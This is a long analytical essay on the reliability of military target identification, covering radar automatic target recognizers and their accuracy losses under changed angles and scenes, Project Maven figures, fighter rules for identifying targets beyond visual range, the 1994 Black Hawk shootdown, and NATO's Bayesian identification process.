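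With 300 images, an identification rate of 70 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 65 to 75 percent, which is precise enough to judge overall accuracy. But 300 images spread evenly over 20 target types leave 15 per type, far too few to show how accuracy on T-72s changes with netting, viewing angle and open hatches. The images Catlin worked with also came from only two depression angles, although the requirement ran from 10 to 45 degrees. MSTAR's planners had described in great detail how battlefield conditions vary, but they used a pooled rate as the pass mark.

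### What independent tests had found by 2005

*Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty 2005), a study by the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, gives results from tests on radar images about as sharp as MSTAR's. Outside evaluators ran several developers' recognizers on images the developers had no access to. The images showed 12 types of target and 15 types of other vehicle at depression angles of 10, 15 and 25 degrees. Backgrounds varied, objects hid some of the vehicles, and the vehicles came in different versions, with doors and hatches open or closed and turrets turned.

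A recognizer's operators can make it more or less sensitive, so the study reports two settings:

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 90% | 50% |
| Detected targets given the right type | 85% | 95% |
| False alarms from the landscape, per km² | 1 | 0.02 |
| Non-targets declared targets | 50% | 10% |

At the sensitive setting, the recognizers scored 85 percent at naming the type, above MSTAR's goal of 70 percent, but they raised about a thousand times as many false alarms as MSTAR's goal allowed. The worst result is in the last row, where half of the vehicles that were not targets were given the name of a target. Among those about the same size as the targets, 90 percent were. With 20 civilian vehicles per target, as in the howitzer example, about one declaration in 12 would be right at the sensitive setting and one in five at the cautious one.

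Dougherty says most developers and testers never looked into this, and calls it a critical issue because the misidentified vehicles could belong to civilians, industry or allies.

The board concluded that recognizers were not ready to release weapons on their own. It said that their error rates, along with limits on hardware size and power, led to restrictions on autonomous use under the rules of engagement and military law. The restrictions had very little downside anywhere near civilian traffic. It is harder to judge whether they also ruled out some safe uses, because the published figures combine all angles, backgrounds and degrees of concealment.

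### From 96 percent to 34 on newer images

Neural networks now recognize targets in the public MSTAR images with about 99 percent accuracy under standard conditions. Those conditions are mild, because the software is usually trained on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and tested on images taken at 15. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes extended tests at 30 and 45 degrees. Most of the public images come from one grassy site.

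Liu and colleagues, who work mainly at China's National University of Defense Technology, built a harder replacement. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to heavy trucks, in five kinds of scene and at four depression angles. They then trained ten recognizers on one set of conditions and tested them on another. The best result in each test was as follows:

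| What changed between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (images divided at random) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarization (the orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 63.2% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 45° | 45.1% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 21.3% |
| Scene, from sandstone and bare soil to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
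| Side of the vehicle, from one 60° arc to the other 300° | 29.0% |

Guessing would give 2.5 percent accuracy. Some of the loss could come from smaller training sets, since the recognizers had about 68,000 training images in the first test and far fewer in the others. But the polarization and depression-angle tests each used 24,361 training images, and the best accuracy was 84.6 percent in the polarization test and 43.1 percent in the depression-angle test, averaged over the three new angles, so most of the loss in the depression-angle test comes from the change in angle.

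The table also overstates how well any single recognizer performed, because different recognizers had the best scores in different rows. SARATR-X, the best under standard conditions, fell from 96.4 percent to 19.5 percent in the new scenes and to 2.7 percent in woodland, which is about as good as guessing. The best recognizer for new scenes had scored only 89.1 percent under standard conditions, so a buyer comparing standard scores would have rejected it.

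Many of the errors in these percentages confuse one civilian truck with another, so the percentages don't measure how often a civilian vehicle is mistaken for a military one. A recognizer that only has to separate tanks from trucks would probably do much better. But the team collected most of its images on dry nights with light wind and parked the vehicles well apart. The results don't cover snow or a crowded car park.

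### What the recognizers were recognizing

A change of scene can lower accuracy this much partly because the recognizer may have learned the ground around the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, removing the vehicle and leaving a narrow frame of ground. A recognizer trained and tested on these frames still picked the right vehicle out of ten 73 percent of the time. Researchers had warned since 2004 that the ground in MSTAR images reveals which vehicle was there. Nobody outside the programme can say exactly why, because the details of how the images were collected are not public.

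Shaya found the same shortcut in the Chinese images, where a recognizer got 63 percent right with the vehicle blanked out. He then trained a recognizer on the two simple scenes and tested it on the three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 96.8 percent on fresh images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent in the new scenes. When he blanked out the background instead of the vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent. The misleading background therefore accounts for only about 8 points of the 74-point drop. Some of the rest may come from clutter close to the vehicle, since the square Shaya left visible was wider than most vehicles. Some may also come from buildings and trees that hide part of the vehicle or cast radar shadows on it.

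SARATR-X, a more advanced model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background more than a model pretrained on ordinary photographs did, and its score on complete images didn't reveal this.

Shaya also measured the effect of angle while keeping the number of training images at 230 per vehicle type. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Training on two or three angles instead of one did not improve accuracy, because each angle then had fewer images, but it might with much more data.

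Shaya's last experiment imitates a military recognizer's library of reference images, which covers most vehicles at most angles but has gaps. He gave the recognizer images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, and images of another 10 only from an angle 45 degrees away. It named those 10 correctly 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when no type had images at the test angle, so filling in most of the library made recognition worse for the vehicles left out. The recognizer mistook nearly 90 percent of the images of those vehicles for one of the 30 types. It seems to have learned that anything seen from the test angle must be one of those 30.

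A user would have trouble noticing this, since the recognizer correctly identified the 30 library types 69 percent of the time at the same angle. Shaya used only civilian vehicles, so applying the result to weapons is a guess. But an army has good reason to collect images of enemy vehicles from every side, and much less reason to do so for every local make of cement mixer. If its library has such gaps, the same effect would make the recognizer mislabel cement mixers as targets, most often at the angles where the library of targets is best.

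### Project Maven: 84, 60 and 30 percent

Far fewer figures are available from military use. The best known concern Project Maven, which began in 2017. Its software finds objects in images from satellites, drones and other sources. Kraus (2026), in a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, calls it arguably the US military's most significant AI project.

The figures come from a Bloomberg article of February 2024. The extract that OODA Loop (2024) reprinted opens with a live-fire exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, where a rocket destroyed a tank. It was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified. By early 2024, Maven's algorithms had also located rocket launchers in Yemen. Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, which ran the exercise, could correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, while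 Maven could do so about 60 percent of the time, and about 30 percent or less in snow.

According to the Kyiv Independent, the comparison covered various types of imaging data, so the 60 percent is a pooled rate over several sensors. The public doesn't know how many images there were, how far away the tanks stood, how many of the snow images showed tanks under trees, or whether the soldiers and the software looked at the same pictures. There is also no matching figure for how often soldiers recognized tanks in snow, so one can't tell whether the software is especially weak in those conditions or whether tanks in snow are simply hard to see.

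The figures also cover only how the software classified actual tanks, the top row of the confusion matrix, and omit how often it declared a truck to be a tank. That rate could have been higher in snow, or it could have been lower if the software made fewer declarations of any kind. An order that bans the recognizer in snow because of the 30 percent figure might therefore protect civilians, or it might only cause the force to miss some targets.

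The numbers are also almost three years old, and recognition software has improved a good deal since, so they are a poor guide to what Maven can do today.

### The Air Force's missile finder

In December 2021, Defense One reported on an experiment described by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. Engineers had trained an algorithm to find a surface-to-surface missile in images that a sensor took at a slanting angle. They then gave it images of several missiles that another sensor took from almost directly overhead. The algorithm was right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence was 90 percent.

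The 90 percent was thus a score and not a tested accuracy, and anyone watching the scores alone would have seen nothing wrong.

The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed for the Air Force's recognizer, and a general's spoken remark doesn't separate their effects. People usually attribute the result to the angle, and Shaya's radar results suggest that angle alone could have been enough. A recognizer trained only at 15 degrees got 88 percent right at that angle and 22 percent at 60 degrees, which is close to the Air Force's 25 percent. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since Shaya's recognizer had to choose among 40 types of vehicle and the Air Force's was looking for one kind of object.

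A change of sensor can matter. Dougherty describes a programme that upgraded its sensor between development and production, then found that its library of target images, collected at great expense, no longer worked as well.

### Which of these conditions an order could name

An officer can put a condition in an order only if someone will be able to tell whether it holds. The conditions in these tests differ a lot in how easy they are to check.

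The force settles the sensor, its frequency band and its polarization when it buys or configures the equipment. The depression angle depends on altitude and distance to the target, so a planner can set it in advance and the aircraft can measure it in flight. It also has one of the largest effects on recognition accuracy. A rule such as "only at depression angles between 20 and 40 degrees" would be short and easy to check, and a weapon could apply it without recognizing anything. Shaya suggests a finer version. For each type the object might be, the system calculates the difference between the present angle and that of the nearest image in the library, and it passes the decision to an analyst when the difference is large. This does not require a better recognizer, because the system already has the angles it needs.

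Nobody can tell from the recognizer's output that a vehicle is missing from its library, but the engineers who built the library can list the missing vehicles before the operation starts. An order could then exclude any area where those vehicles are common. Someone would have to give the list to the people writing the order, and the standard forms for rules of engagement have no entry for it.

Terrain and weather are known only roughly in advance. Maps show woods and towns, and a forecast gives a day or two of warning of snow, so an order lasting several weeks would need someone to check conditions on the day. The limits are also hard to word. "Not in towns" would suit the recognizers in the Chinese tests, which failed in cities because they had trained on sandstone and bare soil, but software trained in cities might well fail on sandstone. Permitting use only in terrain like that of the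 training images would be more accurate, but a pilot can't apply that rule unless somebody turns it into a list of places.

The aircraft knows its own heading, but nobody knows beforehand which side of an enemy vehicle will face the radar. Dudgeon concludes that a recognizer has to be ready for every reasonable orientation. The best accuracy from unfamiliar sides was only 29 percent. An order can do little about this problem, but engineers can address it by collecting images from all around each vehicle before anyone buys the system.

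The enemy mostly controls open hatches, added equipment, netting and partial hiding, and can change them within minutes. Someone on the spot may be able to see these changes. Often, though, the sensor has to detect the vehicle first and then detect that a tree covers half of it, which is harder than detecting a vehicle in the open. If the netting works well, no vehicle appears on the screen, so no one can apply the rule. Civilians are in more danger when the software mistakes a half-hidden truck for a tank. An order could require a second look whenever trees or buildings cover part of an object, but whoever applies it needs a way to notice the cover without relying on the recognizer that made the mistake.

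## Air combat beyond visual range: requiring two identifications

Fighter pilots have had a version of this problem since the 1960s, when radar-guided missiles first let them shoot at aircraft they could not see. Their commanders mostly dealt with unreliable identification by requiring more evidence before pilots could fire. In Vietnam, pilots usually had to see the target themselves, and in the 1991 Gulf War, two different sources had to agree on its identity.

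### Vietnam: back to the eyeball

Crews of the American F-4 Phantom could fire its Sparrow missile at night, through cloud and at targets more than ten miles away. Their radar could detect an aircraft but not tell them whose it was. *The Shootdown of Trigger 4*, a US Air Force study (Harmer and Anderegg, 2001), reports that crews soon realized such shots were often more dangerous to other Americans than to the enemy, and went back to identifying targets by eye. CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, adds that rules of engagement required visual identification only at some times and places. Crews were already reluctant to take long shots because their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was unreliable.

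Relying on eyesight gave up much of the missile's range. CSBA calculated that a pilot searching a quarter of the horizon without a cue has less than an even chance of spotting an approaching aircraft until it is two or three nautical miles away. A pilot who knows from radar where to look can sometimes see a fighter at ten miles, but at that distance it is only a dot, and he can't tell whether it is a MiG or another Phantom.

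*Promise and Reality*, a 2005 Air War College paper by Higby, counts 597 radar-guided missiles fired by US crews over Vietnam, of which only 61 were fired beyond visual range, scoring two kills. The missile's poor performance partly explains the low number of kills. CSBA reports that Sparrows brought down their targets 8 percent of the time from 1965 to 1968, although tests before the war had pointed to 71 percent. The requirement for visual identification therefore prevented fewer kills than the missile's advertised range suggests.

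By 1972 a few F-4s had a device called Combat Tree, which detected the beacons that North Vietnamese MiG-21s used to answer queries from their ground controllers. Combat Tree could listen for the answers or send the query itself. An answer was direct evidence of a MiG, whereas an aircraft that didn't answer an American IFF query might be an American one with a broken transponder. A crew could fire beyond visual range if it had a MiG's answer and was certain that no friendly aircraft were ahead. It was hard to be certain because Navy and Air Force fighters came from different directions and used different radio frequencies, and flights got separated.

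On 29 July 1972 the lead F-4 of Cadillac flight tracked some MiGs with Combat Tree and then lost them. Its crew locked the radar onto another group, which gave no reply. They asked a controller on a Navy ship whether the group was hostile. The controller said yes, a wingman called out a MiG ahead, and the leader fired two missiles at a target he never saw. Moments later an American F-4, Trigger 4, went down nearby. In the 1990s an Air Force researcher judged it "highly probable" that Cadillac had hit it. Harmer and Anderegg's team synchronized five cockpit tapes, interviewed the surviving crews and concluded that a MiG had shot down Trigger 4 and that Cadillac had destroyed a different MiG.

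The Air Force took 29 years to settle whether a single identification had been right. Higby also mentions a slight possibility that one of the two long-range kills in Vietnam was a friendly F-4. Combat records like these cannot be used to calculate a misidentification rate. Visual identification was also fallible. On the way home, Cadillac's leader mistook some F-4s for MiGs and was manoeuvring to shoot before he recognized them.

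### Reading the engine

By 1991 the F-15C's radar could recognize other aircraft without needing a reply from them, a capability called non-cooperative target recognition (NCTR). Air forces keep the details secret, but the best-known method is jet engine modulation. The radar beam enters the target's air intake and bounces off the spinning blades at the front of the engine, which add a rapid flicker to the echo. A disc with 30 blades that turns 100 times a second produces 3,000 flickers a second. The pattern depends on the number of blades and their speed, so software can compare it with a library of known engines.

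This works only when the beam can reach the blades, either from roughly in front or through the exhaust from behind. The fuselage hides them from the side, and a curved intake can hide them even from the front. A pilot may identify a target while closing head-on, then lose the identification when the target turns. NCTR's error rate varies with viewing angle, as it does for the recognizers of parked vehicles.

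As with the T-72, which may belong to a NATO army, knowing an aircraft's type doesn't show whose side it is on. Iraq and France, opponents in 1991, both flew Mirage F1s. A pilot therefore needs two kinds of evidence. *Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014), a paper by a former F-15C pilot, calls them "absence of friendly" and "presence of enemy", and adds that the pilot must have a clear field of fire. An unanswered IFF query is evidence that an aircraft isn't friendly, while an engine that only the enemy uses is evidence that it is hostile.

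### The rule of 1991

Carpenter (1994), in *Joint Operations in the Gulf War*, reconstructed the coalition's rule from interviews with the commanders. Major General John Corder, the deputy commander for air operations, said a pilot needed "two separate, independent, physics-based ways of identifying the guy as hostile". An unknown aircraft was not a legitimate target just because it was unknown. Which fighters could meet the requirement with their own equipment depended on what each service had bought:

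| Fighter | Could query IFF | Could recognize the type electronically | Met the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 (Air Force) | yes | yes | yes |
| F-14 (Navy) | yes | no | no |
| F/A-18 (Navy, Marines) | no | yes | no |

The Navy objected to requiring two identifications. The F-14's Phoenix missile could reach targets 55 or 60 miles away, and some Navy officers suspected the Air Force of wanting the kills for itself. They proposed using AWACS, the Air Force's flying radar station, to tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones. Air Force commanders replied that AWACS could misplace an aircraft by five or six miles, so a pilot might apply a correct identification to the wrong aircraft.

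At sea, Navy pilots could normally engage any aircraft near the fleet that had not been identified as friendly. That rule makes sense around a carrier, because a single attacker can sink it and few other friendly aircraft fly nearby. Over Iraq, the sky was full of coalition aircraft, including stealth aircraft at night, and Lieutenant General Chuck Horner, the air commander, expected little trouble from the Iraqi air force. As in the howitzer example, pilots needed stronger evidence because friendly aircraft far outnumbered hostile ones and missing an enemy would do little harm. Horner wrote to the Navy that "the risk is higher than the benefit".

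He did agree to let F-14s take long shots in areas known to hold no coalition aircraft, where misidentification would hardly matter. The exception was mostly not put into practice. Officers on Horner's staff thought it dangerous, and Carpenter found that the instructions in the daily flying orders effectively blocked it. Corder recalled that the Navy asked to keep everyone else out of a 100-mile radius around Baghdad at night, when the Air Force had its own missions there. A rumour on the first night that an F-14 had shot down a Navy A-6 strengthened the resistance. Carpenter concludes that the rumour was false, though Corder still believed it. Vice Admiral Stan Arthur, the naval commander, accepted most of the reasoning but thought that the Phoenix missile might have brought down more of the Iraqi aircraft that fled to Iran.

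It isn't certain how many kills F-15s made beyond visual range under this rule. Higby works from the official *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, which lists 41 American kills. Pilots had identified 24 of the targets by eye, and one unidentified aircraft flew into the ground, which leaves 16 possible kills beyond visual range. Given the survey's wording, some of those long shots may have missed and a closer shot made the kill. Higby is sure of five, three at 13 nautical miles and two at night, at 16 and 8.5. Even five is more than the four he finds in all earlier wars. He attributes this success to AWACS and NCTR, and also to Iraqi pilots not taking evasive action.

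These numbers are too small to show how safe the rule was. If F-15s made 16 such kills and none of the victims was friendly, the true share of friendly victims could still have been as high as 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### What a count of sources leaves out

The two-source rule counts identifications without weighing their error rates. IFF can be wrong when a friendly transponder is broken or has the wrong code, and NCTR can be wrong or give no result at bad angles, but an identification from either counts as one. The rule therefore accepts two independent sources that are each wrong 20 percent of the time, and both wrong 4 percent of the time, but rejects a single source that is wrong 1 percent of the time. NATO's identification process avoids this by combining sources according to their probabilities, but a pilot with a few seconds to decide can apply the two-source rule without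 knowing any error rates.

Corder describes the two identifications as independent, and the combined error rate depends heavily on that. Suppose the IFF query and the engine reading each misidentify 5 percent of friendly aircraft as enemy. Out of 10,000 friendly aircraft, IFF misidentifies 500. If the errors are independent, the engine reading also misidentifies 5 percent of those 500, which is 25 aircraft, or 0.25 percent of the total. If the engine reading instead repeats half of IFF's errors, both misidentify the same 250 aircraft, or 2.5 percent of the total.

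The effect on the pilot depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. If both sources correctly point to an enemy for 80 percent of hostile aircraft, the probability that a target with two "hostile" readings really is hostile comes out as follows:

| | Both sources wrong | 9 friendly per hostile | 99 friendly per hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.25% | 97% | 76% |
| Half of IFF's errors repeated | 2.5% | 78% | 24% |

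Each source is wrong 5 percent of the time in both rows, so testing the sources separately would not reveal the difference. Testers would have to test both sources on the same aircraft, under the same conditions, and count how often they fail together. Adding sources doesn't remove the problem. With three independent sources, the joint error rate would be 0.0125 percent, but if the third source repeated half of the errors that the other two share, it would be 1.25 percent, a hundred times as high.

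Requiring the two identifications to rely on different physics is a sensible precaution, since a failed transponder doesn't affect a radar reading of an aircraft's engine blades. But both identifications can still fail for the same reason if the people interpreting them share a false belief about whose aircraft are in the sky.

### The Black Hawks, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone, and the lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-built attack helicopters. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed the Air Force's investigation. Its report, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), describes the checks that should have prevented the shootdown.

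The pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the area. Fighters were supposed to search the zone before anyone else entered, and the day's schedule listed the Black Hawks "as required", with no times. The pilots queried the helicopters by IFF and got no consistent reply. They twice reported the contacts to an AWACS. Its crew knew that Black Hawks had flown into the zone, and its equipment was picking up the helicopters' IFF signals, but nobody warned the pilots.

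Each pilot then made one visual pass. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three. Both were probably too fast and too far away to see any markings. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted where a Hind carries weapons. When the lead pilot asked for confirmation, the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

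The Air Force's investigation board blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters and ended with the lead pilot's mistake and the wingman's failure to say that he had not identified the helicopters. The board's president also concluded that the helicopters' use of the wrong IFF code had prevented a reply. GAO found that he was wrong, because on some attempts the lead pilot had used settings that should have displayed a reply whatever the code. The lead pilot had also seen a reply in an encrypted mode, and later said it lasted about a second. Neither the board nor GAO could explain why that mode then failed. Without that explanation, an engineer could not specify which conditions an IFF error rate for this case should cover.

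The four possible sources of identification (IFF, AWACS, the lead pilot's eyes and the wingman's answer) were far from independent. The lead pilot told GAO that he assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, so what he saw depended partly on nobody having told him otherwise. He then named the helicopters in his request to the wingman, before the wingman had identified them himself. In Trsek's reconstruction of the rules, the lead pilot's one brief look satisfied both "absence of friendly" and "presence of enemy", so a single mistake passed both tests.

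The pilots had little to lose by waiting. The helicopters threatened nobody, and according to the operation's mission director, they were slow enough that the fighters could have left to refuel and still caught them inside the zone. Standing orders also required pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to a command officer aboard the AWACS, who could have called it off. The task force's commander thought the pilots had hurried out of rivalry, since two F-16s were due to arrive 10 to 15 minutes later. The operation had by then flown over 50,000 hours without a major accident, so there had been little warning that so many safeguards could fail together.

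Trsek argues that an autonomous weapon with better optics might not have fired. He concedes that the fuel tanks would have looked like weapons to its sensors too. The same problem could arise when a person checks a recognizer's output, because an object that the software misclassifies as a target may also look like one to the person.

Within a day commanders began to change the procedures. They tightened the rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters. They gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, put their flight times in the daily orders, and had white stripes painted on their rotor blades. They also required every aircraft in the operation to confirm by voice, before entering the zone, that its secure IFF worked. Most of these changes made an existing source of identification more reliable instead of adding a new one. The voice check also made the lack of an IFF reply stronger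 evidence that an aircraft was hostile, because friendly aircraft with broken transponders were no longer supposed to be in the zone.

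## NATO's identification process: from a computed probability to a category

The fighter rule of 1991 counted identifications regardless of how often each source was wrong, whereas NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (STANAG 4162, 2009) weighs them by reliability. Software that follows the agreement collects reports from IFF, radar, data links and other sources, computes the probability that a contact belongs to each side, then replaces the probabilities with one of six labels. In the Airbus paper *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, Bodenmüller (2018) notes that the process already runs in reconnaissance aircraft and in naval and ground-based air defence systems.

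*Source Conflicts in Bayesian Identification* (Krüger and Hirschhäuser, 2009) lists the six labels as friend, assumed friend, neutral, suspect, hostile and unknown. They come from a separate agreement, STANAG 1241, which NATO (2005) issued so that allies would use the same terms when exchanging tactical information.

### From a sensor's report to a probability

Suppose an air defence site is tracking a helicopter. (All the numbers here are invented.) Of the helicopters in the area, 60 percent belong to the site's own side, 35 percent are non-aligned, such as air ambulances, and 5 percent are the enemy's. The standard calls these shares the force mix ratio, and they are the prior probabilities, or base rates, for the calculation.

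Two sources report on the helicopter. An IFF query gets no valid reply, and a camera with a recognizer declares "Hind". For each of these declarations, the software uses a stored table to look up how probable the declaration is for every kind of object the source can tell apart. The table contains the error rates from the test report. In this example, the recognizer declares "Hind" for 80 percent of Hinds and 3 percent of other helicopters.

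A second table, the mapping matrix, connects aircraft types to sides. The enemy flies only Hinds, the non-aligned operators fly none, and one in 40 of the site's own helicopters is a Hind that an ally contributed. The recognizer will therefore declare "Hind" for 80 percent of enemy helicopters, 3 percent of non-aligned ones and about 5 percent of the site's own. The mapping matrix also covers types that both sides fly in large numbers, like the Mirage F1 in 1991. Recognizing such a type hardly changes the probabilities.

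The software multiplies across each row and divides each product by the sum of all three:

| True class | Prior | No valid IFF reply | Recognizer declares "Hind" | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own forces | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.0015 | 3% |
| Non-aligned | 35% | 99% | 3% | 0.0104 | 20% |
| Enemy | 5% | 99% | 80% | 0.0396 | 77% |

This is the same calculation as for the howitzers, with one more source and one more class. Multiplying the two middle columns assumes that the sources err independently within each class. The two-source rule depended on the same assumption. The 2009 edition of the standard has a chapter on how to handle sources whose errors are not independent.

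### From a probability to a label

The next step uses a loss table, which holds a number for the harm done by each label in each true case. The software multiplies each loss by the probability of that case, adds up the results for each label, and proposes the label with the lowest total. Bodenmüller prints the layout of such a table with letters in place of the values. With invented values, and his six true classes reduced to three, it could look like this:

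| Label | Own forces | Non-aligned | Enemy | Expected loss for this helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0 | 10 | 100 | 78.9 |
| Assumed friend | 1 | 5 | 50 | 39.5 |
| Neutral | 5 | 0 | 60 | 46.3 |
| Unknown | 5 | 5 | 15 | 12.7 |
| Suspect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Hostile | 100 | 100 | 0 | 23.1 |

"Suspect" has a loss of 10 in every case because somebody has to take a closer look, whoever the helicopter belongs to. It has the lowest expected loss, so the software proposes "suspect", which the operator can accept or reject. When the expected losses are too close to separate the labels, Bodenmüller advises using fixed rules instead.

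With these losses, the process selects "hostile" only when the probability of an enemy is above 90 percent. That threshold follows from the 100s and the 10s, so nobody has to write it down. If the people who prepare the table assign a loss of 40 instead of 100 to calling a harmless helicopter hostile, the threshold drops to 75 percent and this helicopter becomes "hostile" on the same evidence.

### Who fills in the tables

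In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (2000), Stroscher and Schneider call for a separate loss table for each combination of "situational facts", such as the alert state. They drew on their work supporting the standard's development and on a prototype for a German air surveillance centre. Bodenmüller says the software should switch tables, for example, when the alert state rises from peace to tension or when a contact enters a zone the unit defends for its own safety. Switching makes sense because a missed attacker does more damage in a war, but it also means that a contact can go from "suspect" to "hostile" without any new sensor data.

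Changing the priors can also change the label. Suppose headquarters expects an offensive and changes the assumed mix to 50 percent own forces, 30 percent non-aligned and 20 percent enemy. The same two reports now give a 94 percent probability of an enemy, and the label changes to "hostile". The new label is better than the old one if the offensive is real, but if it's a rumour, the mistake affects every contact on the screen at once.

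Some of these numbers come from people's experience. Krüger and Ziegler (2008), in *User-oriented Bayesian identification and its configuration*, propose a way for operators to adapt the process to a new scenario themselves, using results from cognitive psychology to help experts express their knowledge in numbers. Stroscher and Schneider warn that the system gives reasonable results only if its builders have transferred operational experience into it. An expert's estimate of the force mix may be the best available before a war, but the software will multiply it by a tested error rate as if the two were equally reliable.

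### When the tables come from other conditions

Suppose the engineers tested the recognizer on helicopters seen from the side, and this one is approaching head-on. From that angle the recognizer declares "Hind" for only 60 percent of Hinds and for 12 percent of other helicopters, but the software still uses the side-view rates of 80 and 3 percent. With headquarters' new priors, it computes a 94 percent probability that the helicopter is a Hind and proposes "hostile", while the true probability is about 75 percent. The contact therefore has about a one-in-four chance of being harmless, although the loss table was meant to limit the label "hostile" to contacts with at most a one-in-ten chance.

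Smaller errors in the tables often don't matter. Stroscher and Schneider report that a feasibility study of how imprecise stored data affect the result found no problem with known sensors. In the example, too, the recognizer's misidentification rate could rise from 3 to about 5 percent before the label changed. But Stroscher and Schneider also found that live data differ from what the specifications suggest, and that only intensive test periods can settle the values. The study's finding therefore applies to sensors that somebody has already measured in use, not to losses like those of the radar recognizers, whose accuracy fell by half or more at a new angle.

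Bodenmüller describes separate mapping tables for special circumstances, such as when the enemy is jamming a radar, and there could also be one for head-on views. Each table would correspond to one or more cells of the test report. But someone has to run the trials to fill each table, and the software has to select the one that applies at the moment.

Some newer sources may have no table of tested error rates. In Bodenmüller's system, a neural network helps recognize objects in camera images, and its probabilities go straight into the calculation, although they are scores rather than tested error rates. A recognizer like the Air Force's missile finder, which had 90 percent confidence but 25 percent accuracy, would shift the result far in the wrong direction. The system also takes reports from radars that track moving vehicles. If such a radar sends "wheeled vehicle, probability 0.7", the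 software divides the remaining 0.3 equally among all the other classes. Recognizers tend to confuse a few similar classes, so an equal split probably gives too little weight to the most likely wrong answer.

At sea, the other side can deliberately falsify information used to identify a ship. Merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio to avoid collisions. When no intelligence database is on board, Bodenmüller's software infers a ship's allegiance from a three-digit country code in that broadcast. He stresses that the broadcast's content is easy to fake. The software compares it with other information and alerts the operator to discrepancies. The operator can then exclude the broadcast from the calculation or mark the ship as a spoofing target.

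### Watching for a source that has gone wrong

Operators at an air defence site usually don't find out what each contact really was, so they can't count a source's errors directly, but they can count how often it disagrees with the other sources. Krüger (2015) tested this in a simulation of air surveillance in *Gradual vs. Binary Conflicts in Bayesian Networks Applied to Sensor Failure Detection*.

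His measure of conflict uses the same likelihoods as the identification itself. For two sources, write *a* for the probability of the first declaration given a class, and *b* for that of the second. Then

conflict = (average of *a* × average of *b*) / average of (*a* × *b*)

with all averages taken over the classes. A value above 1 means that the two declarations are less likely to occur together than they would be if they were unrelated. Krüger counts a conflict when the value is above 1.052, to ignore small fluctuations.

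For the helicopter, "no valid reply" and "Hind" give a value of 0.72, so there is no conflict. If the recognizer declares "Hind" for one of the site's own helicopters and that helicopter sends a valid reply, the value is about 5, a clear conflict, assuming that 95 percent of own helicopters and 1 percent of others send valid replies. If the recognizer makes the same mistake with an air ambulance, which sends no valid military reply, the value is again 0.72 and the monitor gives no warning. With only these two sources, the monitor can detect that the recognizer has become worse at telling friendly helicopters from Hinds, but it cannot detect errors on civilian helicopters. A third source with information about civilian flights, such as filed flight plans, would help.

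Krüger's best method counts a source's conflicts over the last 100 contacts and compares the number with a reference from normal operation. At a good setting, it detected 90 percent of failing sources and correctly cleared 88 percent of sound ones. However, only about 5 percent of the simulated sources were failing, so only about 28 percent of the alarms would be correct. An operator who switched off a source at every alarm would mostly switch off sound ones. A stricter setting raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures.

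The method is also slow at quiet sites. Krüger has in mind systems that classify hundreds of contacts an hour, which fill the 100-contact window quickly. At a site with five contacts a day, filling it takes almost three weeks. If a change in conditions makes several sources wrong in the same way, they will still agree with each other.

### What the labels keep and what they drop

Six labels hold more information than a yes or no. A commander can send a fighter to look at a "suspect" contact without treating it as an enemy, and a crew that sees "assumed friend" knows the identification isn't firm. But a label can cover a wide range of probabilities. In the example, "suspect" runs from 50 to 90 percent, so a contact that is about as likely to be harmless as not gets the same label as one that is very likely an enemy. The definitions also use words instead of numbers, as when the dictionary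 portal Sõnaveeb defines "assumed friend" as a "probable friend".

The labels also don't show how precisely the rates in the tables were estimated. The recognizer's misidentification rate of 3 percent could come from 3 errors in 100 trials or from 30 in 1,000. With 100 trials, the 95 percent interval for the rate puts the probability of an enemy (with the new priors) anywhere from 85 to 98 percent, which includes the 90 percent threshold. With 1,000 trials, the range is 92 to 96 percent, entirely above the threshold. In both cases, the stored table contains "3 percent" and the operator sees "hostile."

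In *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification*, Krüger and Kratzke (2009) argue that an operator needs to know how far to rely on an identification, and that earlier measures of reliability covered only parts of this. Bodenmüller's system can display the probabilities and alert the operator to conflicts between sources. However, Bodenmüller points out that when systems exchange only final results over a data link such as Link 16, the receiver can't tell what an identification was based on. He prefers to send the likelihoods, as the standard allows. On US displays, under the Department of Defense's *Common Warfighting Symbology* (2008), the frame around a contact's symbol shows its identity.

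### From a label to permission to fire

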